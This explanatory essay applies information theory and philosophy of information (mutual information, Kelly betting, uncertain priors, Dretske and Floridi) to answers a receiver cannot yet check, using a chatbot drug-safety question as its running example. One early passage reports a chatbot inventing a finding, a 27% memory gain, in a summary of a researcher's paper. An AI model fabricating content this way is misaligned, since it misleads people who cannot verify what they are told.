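# When an answer is useful to a receiver who cannot yet check it: criteria from information theory

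## The question and the measures it needs

People often act on answers they cannot check. Patients rely on a doctor's diagnosis, pilots rely on an altimeter, and more and more people rely on the replies of AI systems. Several fields offer criteria for when such an answer is worth having. Information theory, which grew out of Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. Philosophers have asked whether a false message can inform anyone. Decision theorists have studied what a message is worth to someone who has to choose, and computer scientists have studied how it can help someone with limited computing power. These criteria often agree but sometimes differ.

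The *source* is the person, instrument or AI system that sends the answer. The *receiver* is the person or program that gets the answer and may act on it. *Checking* means finding out whether the answer is right without relying on the source's word.

Suppose a woman who takes a daily medicine has a bad headache late at night. She asks an AI chatbot whether she can safely take a common painkiller with her medicine, and the chatbot answers "yes". The pharmacy has closed, she has no training in pharmacology, and she wants to sleep. She must decide whether to take the painkiller based only on that answer.

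Her position is common. Polls in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) show Americans increasingly turning to chatbots, even about their own health. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, only 12 cross-checked the information, while 30 followed the advice. The sample is small, and people both checked and followed chatbots' answers less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

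The woman with the headache lacks the time and skill to check her answer, but other receivers have both and lack access to the facts. Illingworth's *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) recounts how a researcher asked the chatbot Claude to summarise his own paper, a qualitative study of poems about environmental change. The summary claimed that poetry boosts memory by 27%, though the paper did not look at memory at all. He caught the error because he had written the paper. Someone with only the summary could not have caught it until they found the paper, and the obstacle to checking many other answers is also temporary. Some receivers lack computing power. A person given the billionth digit of π may know exactly which calculation would confirm it but be unable to run it. Other answers concern the future, such as whether a bridge will stand for fifty years, and nobody can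 check those until well after the receiver has had to act.

### Surprising, informative, true, useful

The chatbot's "yes" might be surprising, informative, true or useful, and these properties are easy to confuse. An answer is surprising to the extent that the receiver thought it improbable. It is informative, in the information-theoretic sense, to the extent that this source's answers vary with the facts, so that an answer should change what the receiver expects. Whether it is true depends only on how the two drugs interact. It is useful if the woman is better off for having it.

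A coin toss, with heads for "yes", could be as surprising as the chatbot's reply and would be right half the time, but it would teach her nothing about drugs. A false answer can still be informative in an everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer planning for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200 people" is true, but the false statement is more informative, and the caterer would presumably prefer it. An answer can also be true and informative but useless, because the receiver would do the same thing whatever the answer was, as might happen if the woman has no painkillers in the house.

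### Four measures

X is the true answer and Y is the message. The receiver's *prior* is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible values of X before the message arrives. Logarithms are to base 2, so all the amounts below are in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

- *Surprisal* of a particular message y: −log₂ P(y). The less probable the message, the more bits.
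- *Entropy* of X: H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). This is the receiver's uncertainty about the true answer before the message, or the surprisal she should expect on learning it.
- *Conditional entropy* of X given Y: H(X|Y) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(x|y). This is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the message.
- *Mutual information* of X and Y: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). This is the average reduction in uncertainty about the true answer that comes from getting the message.

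*The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac, 2018) gives the usual reasons for measuring information with a logarithm. An event that was certain to happen should carry no information, and the amounts from two independent events should add up. The negative logarithm of an event's probability meets both requirements. It is zero when the probability is 1, and it turns the product of independent events' probabilities into a sum.

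Entropy is also roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone needs to find out X, if they ask the best possible ones. *Mutual information* (Latham and Roudi, 2009) puts this average between H(X) and H(X) + 1. A letter picked at random from the English alphabet, for example, has an entropy of about 4.7 bits (Nautilus, *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication*, 2022). The toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero, so nobody needs to ask anything.

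When X has only two possible values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy depends on p alone:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This *binary entropy* is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the receiver is then certain, and reaches a maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. The curve is symmetric around that point, so h(0.1) and h(0.9) are equal.

### What Shannon left out

Shannon built these measures to design telephone and telegraph systems. He granted that messages frequently have meaning, but set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" because the designer of a telegraph does not know which message a customer will choose. The system has to work for every possible message, whatever it means.

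In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver imagined a sender who can transmit one of two messages, the whole text of the King James Bible or the single word "Yes". If the sender is equally free to choose either, the situation has one bit of information. Information in this sense belongs to the situation as a whole, so it is misleading to credit the bit to either message. Weaver also warned readers not to confuse information with meaning.

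Weaver also distinguished three problems of communication. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols get through. The semantic problem is how precisely they convey the meaning the sender intended. The effectiveness problem is how well the received meaning affects the receiver's conduct "in the desired way". Shannon's theory applies first to the technical problem. Weaver thought it also applied to the other two, because symbols have to arrive before they can convey a meaning or influence conduct.

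The woman's difficulty does not fit neatly under any of the three. The word "yes" reached her screen intact, and she understood it. If she takes the tablet, the message has also affected her conduct. Weaver conceded that defining "desired" here takes a value judgment, and a successful lie would be effective by the liar's standard. *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (Weinberger, 2025) sets out to measure the meaning of a message by the change it makes to a decision, and notes that disinformation can change conduct very effectively. The woman wants to know whether the answer is right, and for that she needs some link between the message and the facts.

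Shannon's mathematics can supply such a link if the fact is treated as the input and the source's answer as the output. In a telegraph system, a sender puts in a symbol, noise corrupts it along the wire, and a possibly different symbol comes out. Here the source takes the place of the noisy wire and a wrong answer is a transmission error, but the formulas stay the same. Isaac goes further and argues that the theory always had an implicit notion of content, in which a signal's meaning (in the sense that smoke means fire) is how it shifts the probabilities of other events. He traces the idea to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where the purpose was to work out what an opaque string of symbols meant.

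### One question and one fallible source

The source's *reliability*, q, is the probability that its answer is right. We assume that q is the same whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", and that the receiver knows q, though in practice she often does not. Latham and Roudi work through the same case as a channel that transmits zeros and ones.

Start with a receiver who has no idea either way, so that her prior for "yes" is 0.5.

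1. Her uncertainty before the message is h(0.5) = 1 bit.
2. The source sends "yes" with probability 0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q), which equals 0.5 whatever q is.
3. Given "yes", the probability that "yes" is right is (0.5 × q) / 0.5 = q. The same holds for "no".
4. Her remaining uncertainty is therefore h(q), and the message carries 1 − h(q) bits.

For q = 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the message carries 0.531 bits. The same calculation gives the other rows.

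| Reliability q | Surprisal of "yes" | Uncertainty left, h(q) | Mutual information, 1 − h(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 1 bit | 0.081 | 0.919 |

Surprisal is one bit in every row of the table. An answer from a coin surprises this receiver as much as an answer from a nearly perfect expert, so surprisal does not indicate how much she learns.

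In the row for q = 0, the source is always wrong, but it still gives a full bit because a receiver who knows this can reverse every answer. In Shannon's terms, the source only distorts the signal, because each input always yields the same output and no two inputs yield the same one, so the receiver can undo the change. A receiver who instead takes the source to be reliable will believe the wrong answer every time.

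For q = 0.99, Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. Its rate is 919 bits a second. Shannon wrote that one's first impulse might be to subtract the ten expected errors and get 990, but this is too high because the recipient does not know where the errors are. At q = 0.5 the same subtraction would give 500 bits a second, when the recipient could do as well by disconnecting the line and tossing a coin. Likewise, if ten answers in a thousand are wrong and the receiver cannot check them, she loses 81 bits, because every one of the thousand is slightly in doubt.

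Shannon also showed how much information checking would have to add. He imagined an observer who sees both what was sent and what was received, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. Over a long run of messages, the observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small share of the errors if that channel's capacity equals the conditional entropy, but not if it is lower. For a source with q = 0.9 and an even prior, the corrections require about 469 bits per thousand answers. This result applies to long runs with efficient coding, so a receiver with a single answer still needs to know whether that answer is right.

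Suppose only the prior changes. The woman is already fairly confident that the painkiller is safe, with a prior of 0.9 for "yes", and q is still 0.9. Out of 1,000 such questions, the true answer is "yes" for 900, and the source answers "yes" to 810 of these and "no" to 90. The true answer is "no" for the other 100, and the source answers "no" to 90 of these and "yes" to 10.

So she gets "yes" 820 times, and it is right 810 times, which raises her probability that the correct answer is "yes" from 0.9 to 810/820, or about 0.988. She gets "no" 180 times, and it is right only 90 times, so a "no" lowers that probability to 0.5.

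Latham and Roudi give a formula for the amount of information that works for any prior. It subtracts h(q) from the entropy of the message, which here gives h(0.82) − h(0.9) = 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. The h(q) term is the variation in the answers that is due to the source's own errors. Weaver called this kind of information "spurious", since noise makes messages more varied without making them more useful.

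Calculating from the receiver's side gives the same figure. Her uncertainty starts at h(0.9) = 0.469 bits, which matches the earlier number only because her prior happens to equal q. It falls to 0.095 bits after a "yes" and rises to 1 bit after a "no". The average is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, so the answer reduces her uncertainty by an average of 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits.

The source is as accurate as before, but it gives less than half as many bits to a receiver who was already fairly sure. It would give none if she had been certain. The number of bits in an answer therefore depends on both the source's accuracy and how sure the receiver already was.

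It is also an average, so it can hide large differences between messages. Shannon proved that, on average, learning one thing never increases uncertainty about another, but a single message can increase it, and a "no" here more than doubles her uncertainty. Weinberger's measure, Σ P(x|y) log₂ [P(x|y) / P(x)], applies to a single message and grows as the message moves the receiver's probabilities further from where they started. By this measure "yes" carries 0.096 bits and "no" carries 0.737, and weighting them by how often each occurs gives 0.211 again. So "no" changes her probabilities more than "yes" does, even though it leaves her undecided. Whether it should also keep her from taking the tablet depends on what she stands to gain or lose.

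Weinberger's measure also depends on what the receiver believes about the source. In his example, a cash register adds up a shopkeeper's sales for the day. The total would normally make the shopkeeper's estimate more precise, but a shopkeeper who thinks the software is buggy and trusts manual addition more will ignore the total, so its pragmatic information is zero.

### Five criteria

In a 1950 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Shannon cautioned against expecting one concept of information to serve every application. His own theory has a clear gap in how it treats the digits of π. They have zero entropy because a machine can compute each one with certainty, and in principle the receiver could build a second machine and do without the message. Shannon added that this may be impractical, and a receiver who cannot build the machine does learn something from the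 digits.

There are at least five criteria for judging an answer that the receiver cannot yet check. On the view closest to Shannon's, an answer informs her if it correlates with the facts, meaning that the mutual information between the two is above zero. On a stricter view, only true messages inform, so a false "yes" does not inform her even if it comes from an excellent source. Decision theorists ask whether she can expect to choose better with the message than without it. If she lacks computing power, an answer may be useful because it gives her something she could not have worked out, even if it followed from what she already knew. On a view from the theory of computation, an answer is useful only if she can detect when relying on it is failing to get her what she wants.

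## The view that a message informs if it is correlated with the facts

The view closest to Shannon's is that an answer informs a receiver if it correlates with the facts, whether or not the receiver can check it. Most people who read a household thermometer could never test it. They have no other instrument they know to be accurate, and few could explain how the thermometer works. They still learn the temperature from it, because its readings rise and fall with the temperature.

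Mutual information fits this view well. Calculating it requires only the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of fact and message. The formula has no term for whether the receiver can check the message or ever learns the truth.

Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* defends a philosophical version of the view, on which a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. Scarantino drops the philosopher Fred Dretske's requirement that a signal make the fact certain, because he wants a theory that covers alarm calls and facial expressions, which are rarely perfect signals. Alarm calls are also a good argument for leaving checking out of the definition, since an animal that waits to see the eagle before reacting loses most of the call's benefit.

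For a single message y and a single possible fact x, Scarantino measures the change in the probability of x as log₂ [P(x|y) / P(x)]. If the source has q = 0.9 and the receiver has an even prior, a right answer raises the probability of the truth from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of 0.848 bits. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.1, a change of −2.322 bits, which is almost three times as large. But right answers are nine times as common, so the receiver gains on average, even though she cannot tell which answers are right. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, which gives the familiar 0.531 bits.

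### Whose probabilities count

The correlation has to hold in some probability distribution, but the view does not specify whose distribution to use. Scarantino cites an example from the statistician I. J. Good in which a birdwatcher knows that she lives in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. If the first bird she sees is a black crow, she is probably in the second world, so the black crow is evidence against the claim that all crows are black. The same bird would support the claim for someone with different background data.

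Scarantino's definition allows background data that nobody has. He says that an explanation of what an actual receiver does has to use the data available to that receiver. The difference matters when a source is always wrong, because such a source helps only a receiver whose background data include that fact.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, finds the same gap in a simple game devised by the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it. Skyrms, too, measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. He points out that this quantity can be at its maximum, with the signals identifying the state perfectly, even when the receiver always responds with the wrong act.

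### A source of unknown reliability

Suppose the woman with the headache typed "Is it safe to take these together, or is there a risk?" and the chatbot answered "yes". She does not know which of the two questions it answered, and thinks each equally likely. The chatbot is right nine times in ten about whichever question it answered. So as an answer to "is it safe?", its "yes" has a reliability of either 0.9 or 0.1.

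1. If q is 0.9, "yes" should raise her probability that the painkiller is safe from 0.5 to 0.9. If q is 0.1, "yes" should lower it to 0.1.
2. With an even prior, "yes" is as probable under one value of q as under the other, so the answer gives her no hint about q.
3. Her new probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is where she started.

The message carries 0 bits for her. If she knew which question the chatbot had answered, it would carry 0.531 bits in either case, because she could reverse the answer if necessary.

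For one answer and an even prior, the information she gets depends only on m, the average reliability she expects, and equals 1 − h(m) bits. If she thought a reliability of 0.9 was three times as likely as 0.1, m would be 0.7 and the answer would carry 0.119 bits. Because h is concave, h(m) is never below the average of h(q) over the reliabilities q she considers possible, so doubt about reliability can only reduce what she expects to learn.

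The missing information is still in the messages, but she cannot use it for any single decision. Suppose she asks about two different painkillers in the same ambiguous way, and the chatbot reads both questions alike and answers "yes" twice. The two answers are both right or both wrong with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whichever value q has. So she can be fairly confident that the painkillers are both safe or both unsafe, but she cannot tell which. With a thousand such questions, the answers carry about 530 bits about the thousand facts taken together and none about any one of them. Learning which reading the chatbot used would add one more bit and give her the full 531. She could work that out from answers whose truth she already knew, but she has none.

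### A source that the receiver trusts too much

A receiver who doesn't know how reliable a source is loses, at worst, the benefit its answer would have given her. If she holds a false belief about its reliability, she can lose much more, and a result about gambling quantifies this loss.

Shannon's theorems give the rate of information a practical meaning only where a sender can encode long runs of messages. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked for a meaning that would hold without coding. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams, early enough for the gambler to bet at even money. If the wire never made errors, the gambler would stake everything on each game and double his capital every time. Kelly measured growth by the base-2 logarithm of capital, so the gambler's capital would grow at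 one bit per bet.

Now let each report be right with probability q. The gambler could still stake everything, and this would maximise his expected capital. It would also bankrupt him at the first wrong report. Suppose he stakes a fraction f of his capital each time instead. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so over many bets his growth per bet settles at

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

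This is greatest when f = 2q − 1. Substituting gives G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), or 1 − h(q), which is the mutual information between report and result. For q = 0.8 he should stake 60% of his capital, and he gains 0.278 bits per bet, or about 21%.

Kelly's gambler knows q. Suppose another gambler has the same wire and believes, wrongly, that its reliability is b. He stakes 2b − 1, so a win multiplies his capital by 2b and a loss by 2(1 − b), but wins still come at the true rate q:

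G = 1 + q log₂ b + (1 − q) log₂(1 − b)

If b is 0.99, he stakes 98%, and his growth is 1 + 0.8 × (−0.0145) + 0.2 × (−6.644) = −0.340 bits per bet. In a typical run of ten bets, with eight wins and two losses, the gambler who knows that q is 0.8 turns $100 into about $687, while the one who believes it is 0.99 is left with about $9.

Subtracting the second growth rate from the first gives the cost of the mistake:

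q log₂ (q / b) + (1 − q) log₂ [(1 − q) / (1 − b)]

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the true probabilities from the believed ones. For a true distribution P and a believed distribution B, it is D(P‖B) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / B(x)]. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them usually changes its value. Here it equals 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.01) = 0.618 bits, which is the difference between 0.278 and −0.340.

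| Believed reliability (true q = 0.8) | Stake | Growth per bet, bits | Cost of the error, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0.278 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.146 | 0.132 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.241 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.278 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.214 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 98% | −0.340 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 100% | ruin | infinite |

A gambler who trusts the wire too little forgoes at most 0.278 bits, the amount he would forgo by ignoring it, provided he does not bet against it. But there is no limit to what he can lose by trusting it too much. Moderate errors in either direction do little harm, and he still makes money at any believed reliability between 0.5 and about 0.96.

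Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, give the general formula for fair odds, in which growth equals the mutual information minus the average divergence of the true probabilities from the believed ones. The first term is what the source provides, and the second is what the receiver loses through mistaken beliefs. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) expresses the same growth as the bookmaker's divergence from the truth minus the gambler's. A bookmaker who offers even money is 0.278 bits from the truth, and the overconfident gambler is 0.618 bits from it in the opposite direction. The gambler therefore loses, even though he has inside information and the bookmaker has none.

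He calculates that the wire carries 0.919 bits per report, so he expects his capital to grow by almost 90% with each bet, when it is shrinking by a fifth.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes the common precaution of betting only a fixed fraction of the stake given by Kelly's rule. Halving the stake would raise the growth rate of the gambler who believes 0.99 from −0.340 to 0.266 bits per bet, almost the best possible. The growth rate of the gambler with the correct belief would drop from 0.278 to 0.200. The precaution seems worthwhile for anyone who doubts their own estimate of a source.

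Kelly's equation of bits with money has limits, some of which he set out himself. It holds for someone who can reinvest. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the better prospect each time. Believing that its probability of winning is 0.99 when it is really 0.8 costs him nothing, since he would place the same bet either way. The woman with one tablet and one decision may be closer to this gambler than to one who can reinvest, though a bad interaction could harm her far more than losing a dollar would harm him.

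Unlike Kelly's gambler, she may also never find out whether the answer was right, even if she takes the tablet and feels fine. He learns the result of every game when the bookmaker pays or does not pay, so he can notice if the wire is less reliable than he thought.

### When sender and receiver have different priors

A receiver can also be wrong about what the source meant. Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, points out that the standard theory assumes both parties know the set of possible messages and engineers design the encoder and decoder together. People and machines that communicate for the first time lack this common knowledge and joint design.

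Efficient codes give short expressions to probable messages, so both parties need to agree on which messages are probable. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a speaker says the number *n* to mean the *n*th most likely thought. This is close to the shortest possible code, but if the listener's ranking has one extra thought at the top, every number will convey the wrong thought.

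Juba and colleagues designed a code that works despite such differences. It uses a shared dictionary that links each expression to several possible meanings, as a natural language does. The receiver picks whichever of those meanings she thinks most likely. The sender does not know her prior, but he knows that neither of them gives any meaning more than α times the probability that the other gives it. He uses the shortest expression for which his intended meaning is, by his own prior, more than α² times as probable as any other meaning the dictionary allows.

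Suppose α is 2. Under the chatbot's prior, a short reply means "safe with your medicine" with probability 0.5 and "safe for most people" with probability 0.2. The woman's probabilities could then be as far off as 0.25 and 0.4, and she would take the wrong meaning. If the chatbot's second probability were 0.1, hers could be at worst 0.25 and 0.2, and she would still understand correctly. A factor of α² between the chatbot's two probabilities allows for hers being α times lower for the right meaning and α times higher for the wrong one. When the factor is too small, the sender has to use a longer expression.

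The average message takes at most H + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, where H is the entropy of the sender's prior. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that no code that always works can add much less than 2 log₂ α bits. If the parties accept a probability ε of misunderstanding, the extra length falls to about log₂ α + log₂ (1/ε). For α = 1,024 and a one-in-a-hundred risk, that is roughly 17 extra bits instead of 20.

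Braverman and Juba explain that in some related problems, such as when the sender has only an approximation to the true distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the number of extra bits needed, which is then at most log₂ α. The number is about twice that here because the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior and must choose an expression that works for every prior she might have.

A sender can try a shorter message first if the receiver can check the result. Juba and colleagues note that if a computer and a printer have a simple test for whether the right document arrived, such as a checksum, the sender can start with a small α, which allows for only a small difference between them, and try a larger one if the test fails. Without a test, the sender has to allow for the largest likely difference from the start. Similarly, a chatbot that knows little about its user would have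 to spell out the dose, the other medicine and the condition it is assuming.

The scheme also assumes that both parties hold the same string of random bits, from which the shared dictionary is built. *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012) describes this as a major assumption. *The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication* (2017) raises the same difficulty for a related problem, since it is unclear why two parties who do not even agree on what they are computing would agree on the random bits. Juba and colleagues concede that their code treats all misunderstandings as equally bad, when some matter much more than others. Even a perfect code would only ensure that the woman understood what the chatbot meant, which could still be false.

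### Is a prior over reliability enough?

The main objection to the correlation view is that it assumes knowledge that a receiver who cannot check the answer lacks. Any figure in bits depends on a joint distribution of answers and facts. If this is the true distribution, an answer may inform the woman even though she cannot tell that it does or how far to rely on it. If it is the distribution she believes in, a worthless source can count as an excellent one. For example, if she believes a coin is 99% reliable, she will calculate that it carries 0.919 bits, but a gambler who staked his money according to that belief would lose 2.33 bits per bet.

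Bayesians reply that a receiver does not need to know the reliability, because a prior over it, combined with her prior over the facts, gives her a complete joint distribution. This is a strong reply. Suppose a gambler thinks the wire's reliability is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.6. He bets as if it were the average, 0.795, and since the true value is 0.8, he gains 0.278 bits per bet. Had he been certain of 0.99, he would have been ruined. If he thought 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely, he would stake nothing and lose nothing. He can never expect to lose by his own estimate, because his expected gain is 1 − h(m), where m is the average, and this is never negative. Similarly, thermometer owners do not know their instrument's error rate, but they have good reason to think that thermometers in general do far better than chance.

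But a prior over reliability can be as wrong as a single figure. A gambler who divides his belief equally between 0.99 and 1 will bet as if the reliability were 0.995 and lose 0.535 bits per bet. If he saw only the reports and never learned the results, he could not discover his error, because with evenly matched teams the wire reports each team as the winner half the time, whatever its reliability.

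Unchecked answers can change a receiver's trust in their source when she already has an opinion on the question. Suppose she is 90% sure that the painkiller is safe and thinks the source equally likely to have a reliability of 0.9 or 0.1. A "yes" leaves her 90% sure about the painkiller, but it raises her probability that the source's reliability is 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.82. She trusts the source more because it agreed with her. If her opinion was mistaken, so is her new trust, and she will carry it over to the next question.

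Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to study this problem. Their agents reasoned optimally except that they did not know how good their evidence was. Some agents reached accurate beliefs despite misjudging its quality, but in some conditions no strategy for estimating quality helped. The Bayesian reply therefore answers the objection that the correlation view is incomplete, because a prior over reliability always gives the woman a definite probability to act on. But how well she does by acting on it depends on how close that prior is to the source's true reliability, and she has to get the prior from somewhere other than the answer.

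## The view that only true messages inform

On the correlation view, a good source informs the receiver on average, and any wrong answers it gives are a drawback of relying on it. Some philosophers take the stricter view that a wrong answer informs nobody. Ordinary speech gives this view some support. If a clerk sends a passenger to the wrong platform, the passenger will complain that he misinformed her, and few people would say that he also gave her information.

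*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarises a version of this view from Dretske's 1981 book. Shannon's measures are averages, but Dretske points out that the content of messages cannot be averaged. For example, the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married have no average content, even if each carries 5 bits. His definition therefore applies to one message and one receiver. A signal carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows (k), but less than 1 given k alone.

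In the woman's case, s is the painkiller, F is the property of being safe with her medicine, and the signal is the chatbot's "yes". k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. On this definition, a fuel gauge can carry the information that a tank is half full only if the tank is half full. Dretske says false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

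He explains k with an example in which a peanut lies under one of four shells. Two people watch someone lift the third shell and find nothing there. One of them has already seen that the first two shells are empty, so for her the probability that the peanut is under the fourth shell rises from 1/2 to 1. The empty third shell therefore carries the information, for her, that the peanut is under the fourth. For the other person that probability rises only from 1/4 to 1/3, and he learns only that the peanut is not under the third shell.

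A receiver's prior similarly affected the number of bits in a message. But k contains only what the receiver knows, and nobody can know something false. If the second person wrongly believed that the first two shells were empty, he might feel certain that the peanut was under the fourth, but the third shell would still not carry that information.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske wanted information to be what makes knowledge possible, and he thought that high probability was not enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability of red is 0.94, but nobody can know from this alone that the ball is red. Similarly, someone with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery cannot know before the draw that their ticket will lose.

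He also argued that any lower threshold would have strange results. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a message gave a probability of 0.91 that the painkiller is safe and 0.91 that the tablet is in date. The message would carry the information that each is true, but not the information that both are true, because the probability of both is 0.83 if the two facts are independent.

A threshold below 1 would also violate what Dretske calls the *xerox principle*, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, as a copy of a copy does. Suppose the chatbot is right nine times in ten, and a friend passes its answer on to the woman correctly nine times in ten. The answer she receives is right if neither or both of them made an error, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chain would then fall short of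 a threshold of 0.9, even though each link meets it.

By this definition, a source with q = 0.9 never carries the information that the answer is "yes". After a "yes", the probability that the painkiller is safe is 0.9 for a receiver with an even prior and 0.988 for one who was already 90% sure it was safe, and neither figure is 1. The source still carries 0.531 bits on average to the first receiver. Dretske's theory allows for this because he held that information *about* something comes in degrees, while the information *that* something is so does not.

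Dretske also requires more than truth. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives the example of a clock whose battery ran flat at 6:30 pm. Someone who looks at it at 6:30 pm the next day reads the right time, but given what the clock shows, the probability that it is 6:30 pm is only 1 in 1,440. The clock does not carry the information that it is 6:30 pm, because it would have shown the same time at any other minute of the day.

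### How a receiver can learn from a source she has not checked

An obvious objection is that no real instrument makes anything certain. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken or break, or a prankster could interfere with the wires. Dretske replies that measuring information always means holding some conditions fixed. He calls these the *channel conditions* and sets the probability that they fail at zero. If every conceivable fault counted as a real possibility, no signal would carry information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if dust and air molecules counted as things in it. He concedes that deciding which conditions are stable enough to treat this way is partly a practical matter.

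Channel conditions explain how someone can learn from a source without checking it. If the voltmeter's spring is sound, a reading of 9 volts carries the information that the voltage is 9 volts, even if the person reading it has never tested the spring or doesn't know there is one. Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information, so this person can know the voltage without evidence that the voltmeter works. He wanted a theory on which a frog or a dog could know things too.

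The belief must come from the feature of the signal that carries the information. In Dretske's example, a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If other people might have been knocking, someone who hears this pattern but would have believed the friend was there after any knock does not know that he is there. Likewise, a woman who believes a chatbot because of its confident tone does not learn from it if it sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

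Whether channel conditions can also help a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten depends on which questions it gets wrong. If it could err on any question, nobody can reasonably set the probability of error at zero. Suppose instead that it is always right about common drugs, which make up 90% of questions, and always wrong about rare ones. Its overall reliability is still 0.9, and its answer still carries 0.531 bits to a receiver who cannot tell common drugs from rare ones. But if her drugs are common, its "yes" carries the information that the painkiller is safe, provided that the kind of drug counts as fixed.

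She could not tell which of these chatbots she was using. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes a similar predicament. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn. Most people would say that he knows it is a barn, until they hear that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Even if Henry is looking at a real barn, a facade would look the same to him. Whether he knows it is a barn depends on facts about the district that he has not noticed.

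### Floridi and the problem of contradictions

A different route to the truth requirement starts from the content of statements. In the early 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed to measure how much a statement says by how many possibilities it excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their two measures for a statement s with prior probability p(s):

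cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂ [1 / (1 − cont(s))] = −log₂ p(s)

Let A be "the painkiller is safe with this medicine" and B be "the tablet is in date". Each can be true or false, so there are four possibilities, each with a probability of 1/4 under the measures.

| Statement | Possibilities it excludes | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.415 bits |
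| A | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A and B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| A and not A | 4 of 4 | 1 | infinite |

The calculation does not depend on which possibility is actual, so "A and B" scores 2 bits even if taking both drugs together would put the woman in hospital. The contradiction in the last row gets the highest score because it excludes every possibility. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this strange result, saying that they did not mean information to imply truth and that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

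*In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (Floridi, 2007) takes the result as a sign that the theory lacks a truth requirement. Floridi defines information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. He starts by counting every statement as information, then tightens the definition. He excludes statements that are true whatever happens, since nobody learns how a coin landed from "heads or tails", and he also excludes contradictions.

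An opponent could stop there and count every statement that might be either true or false as information. Floridi answers that a database would then become more informative with each new entry, even if every second entry denied the one before it. Someone who receives a message and then its denial learns nothing if they cannot tell which is reliable. If the woman asked twice and got "yes" and then "no" from equally reliable sources, she would know no more than before she asked.

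This shows that inconsistent messages can cancel out, but it gives no reason to exclude a single consistent falsehood. Floridi relies on a further argument about loss to rule that out. Suppose the last manuscript of an ancient work correctly records that the philosopher Sextus Empiricus died in a certain year, and a copyist writes instead that he was alive. Floridi thinks that information has been lost, and that a theory counting the false sentence as information cannot explain the loss.

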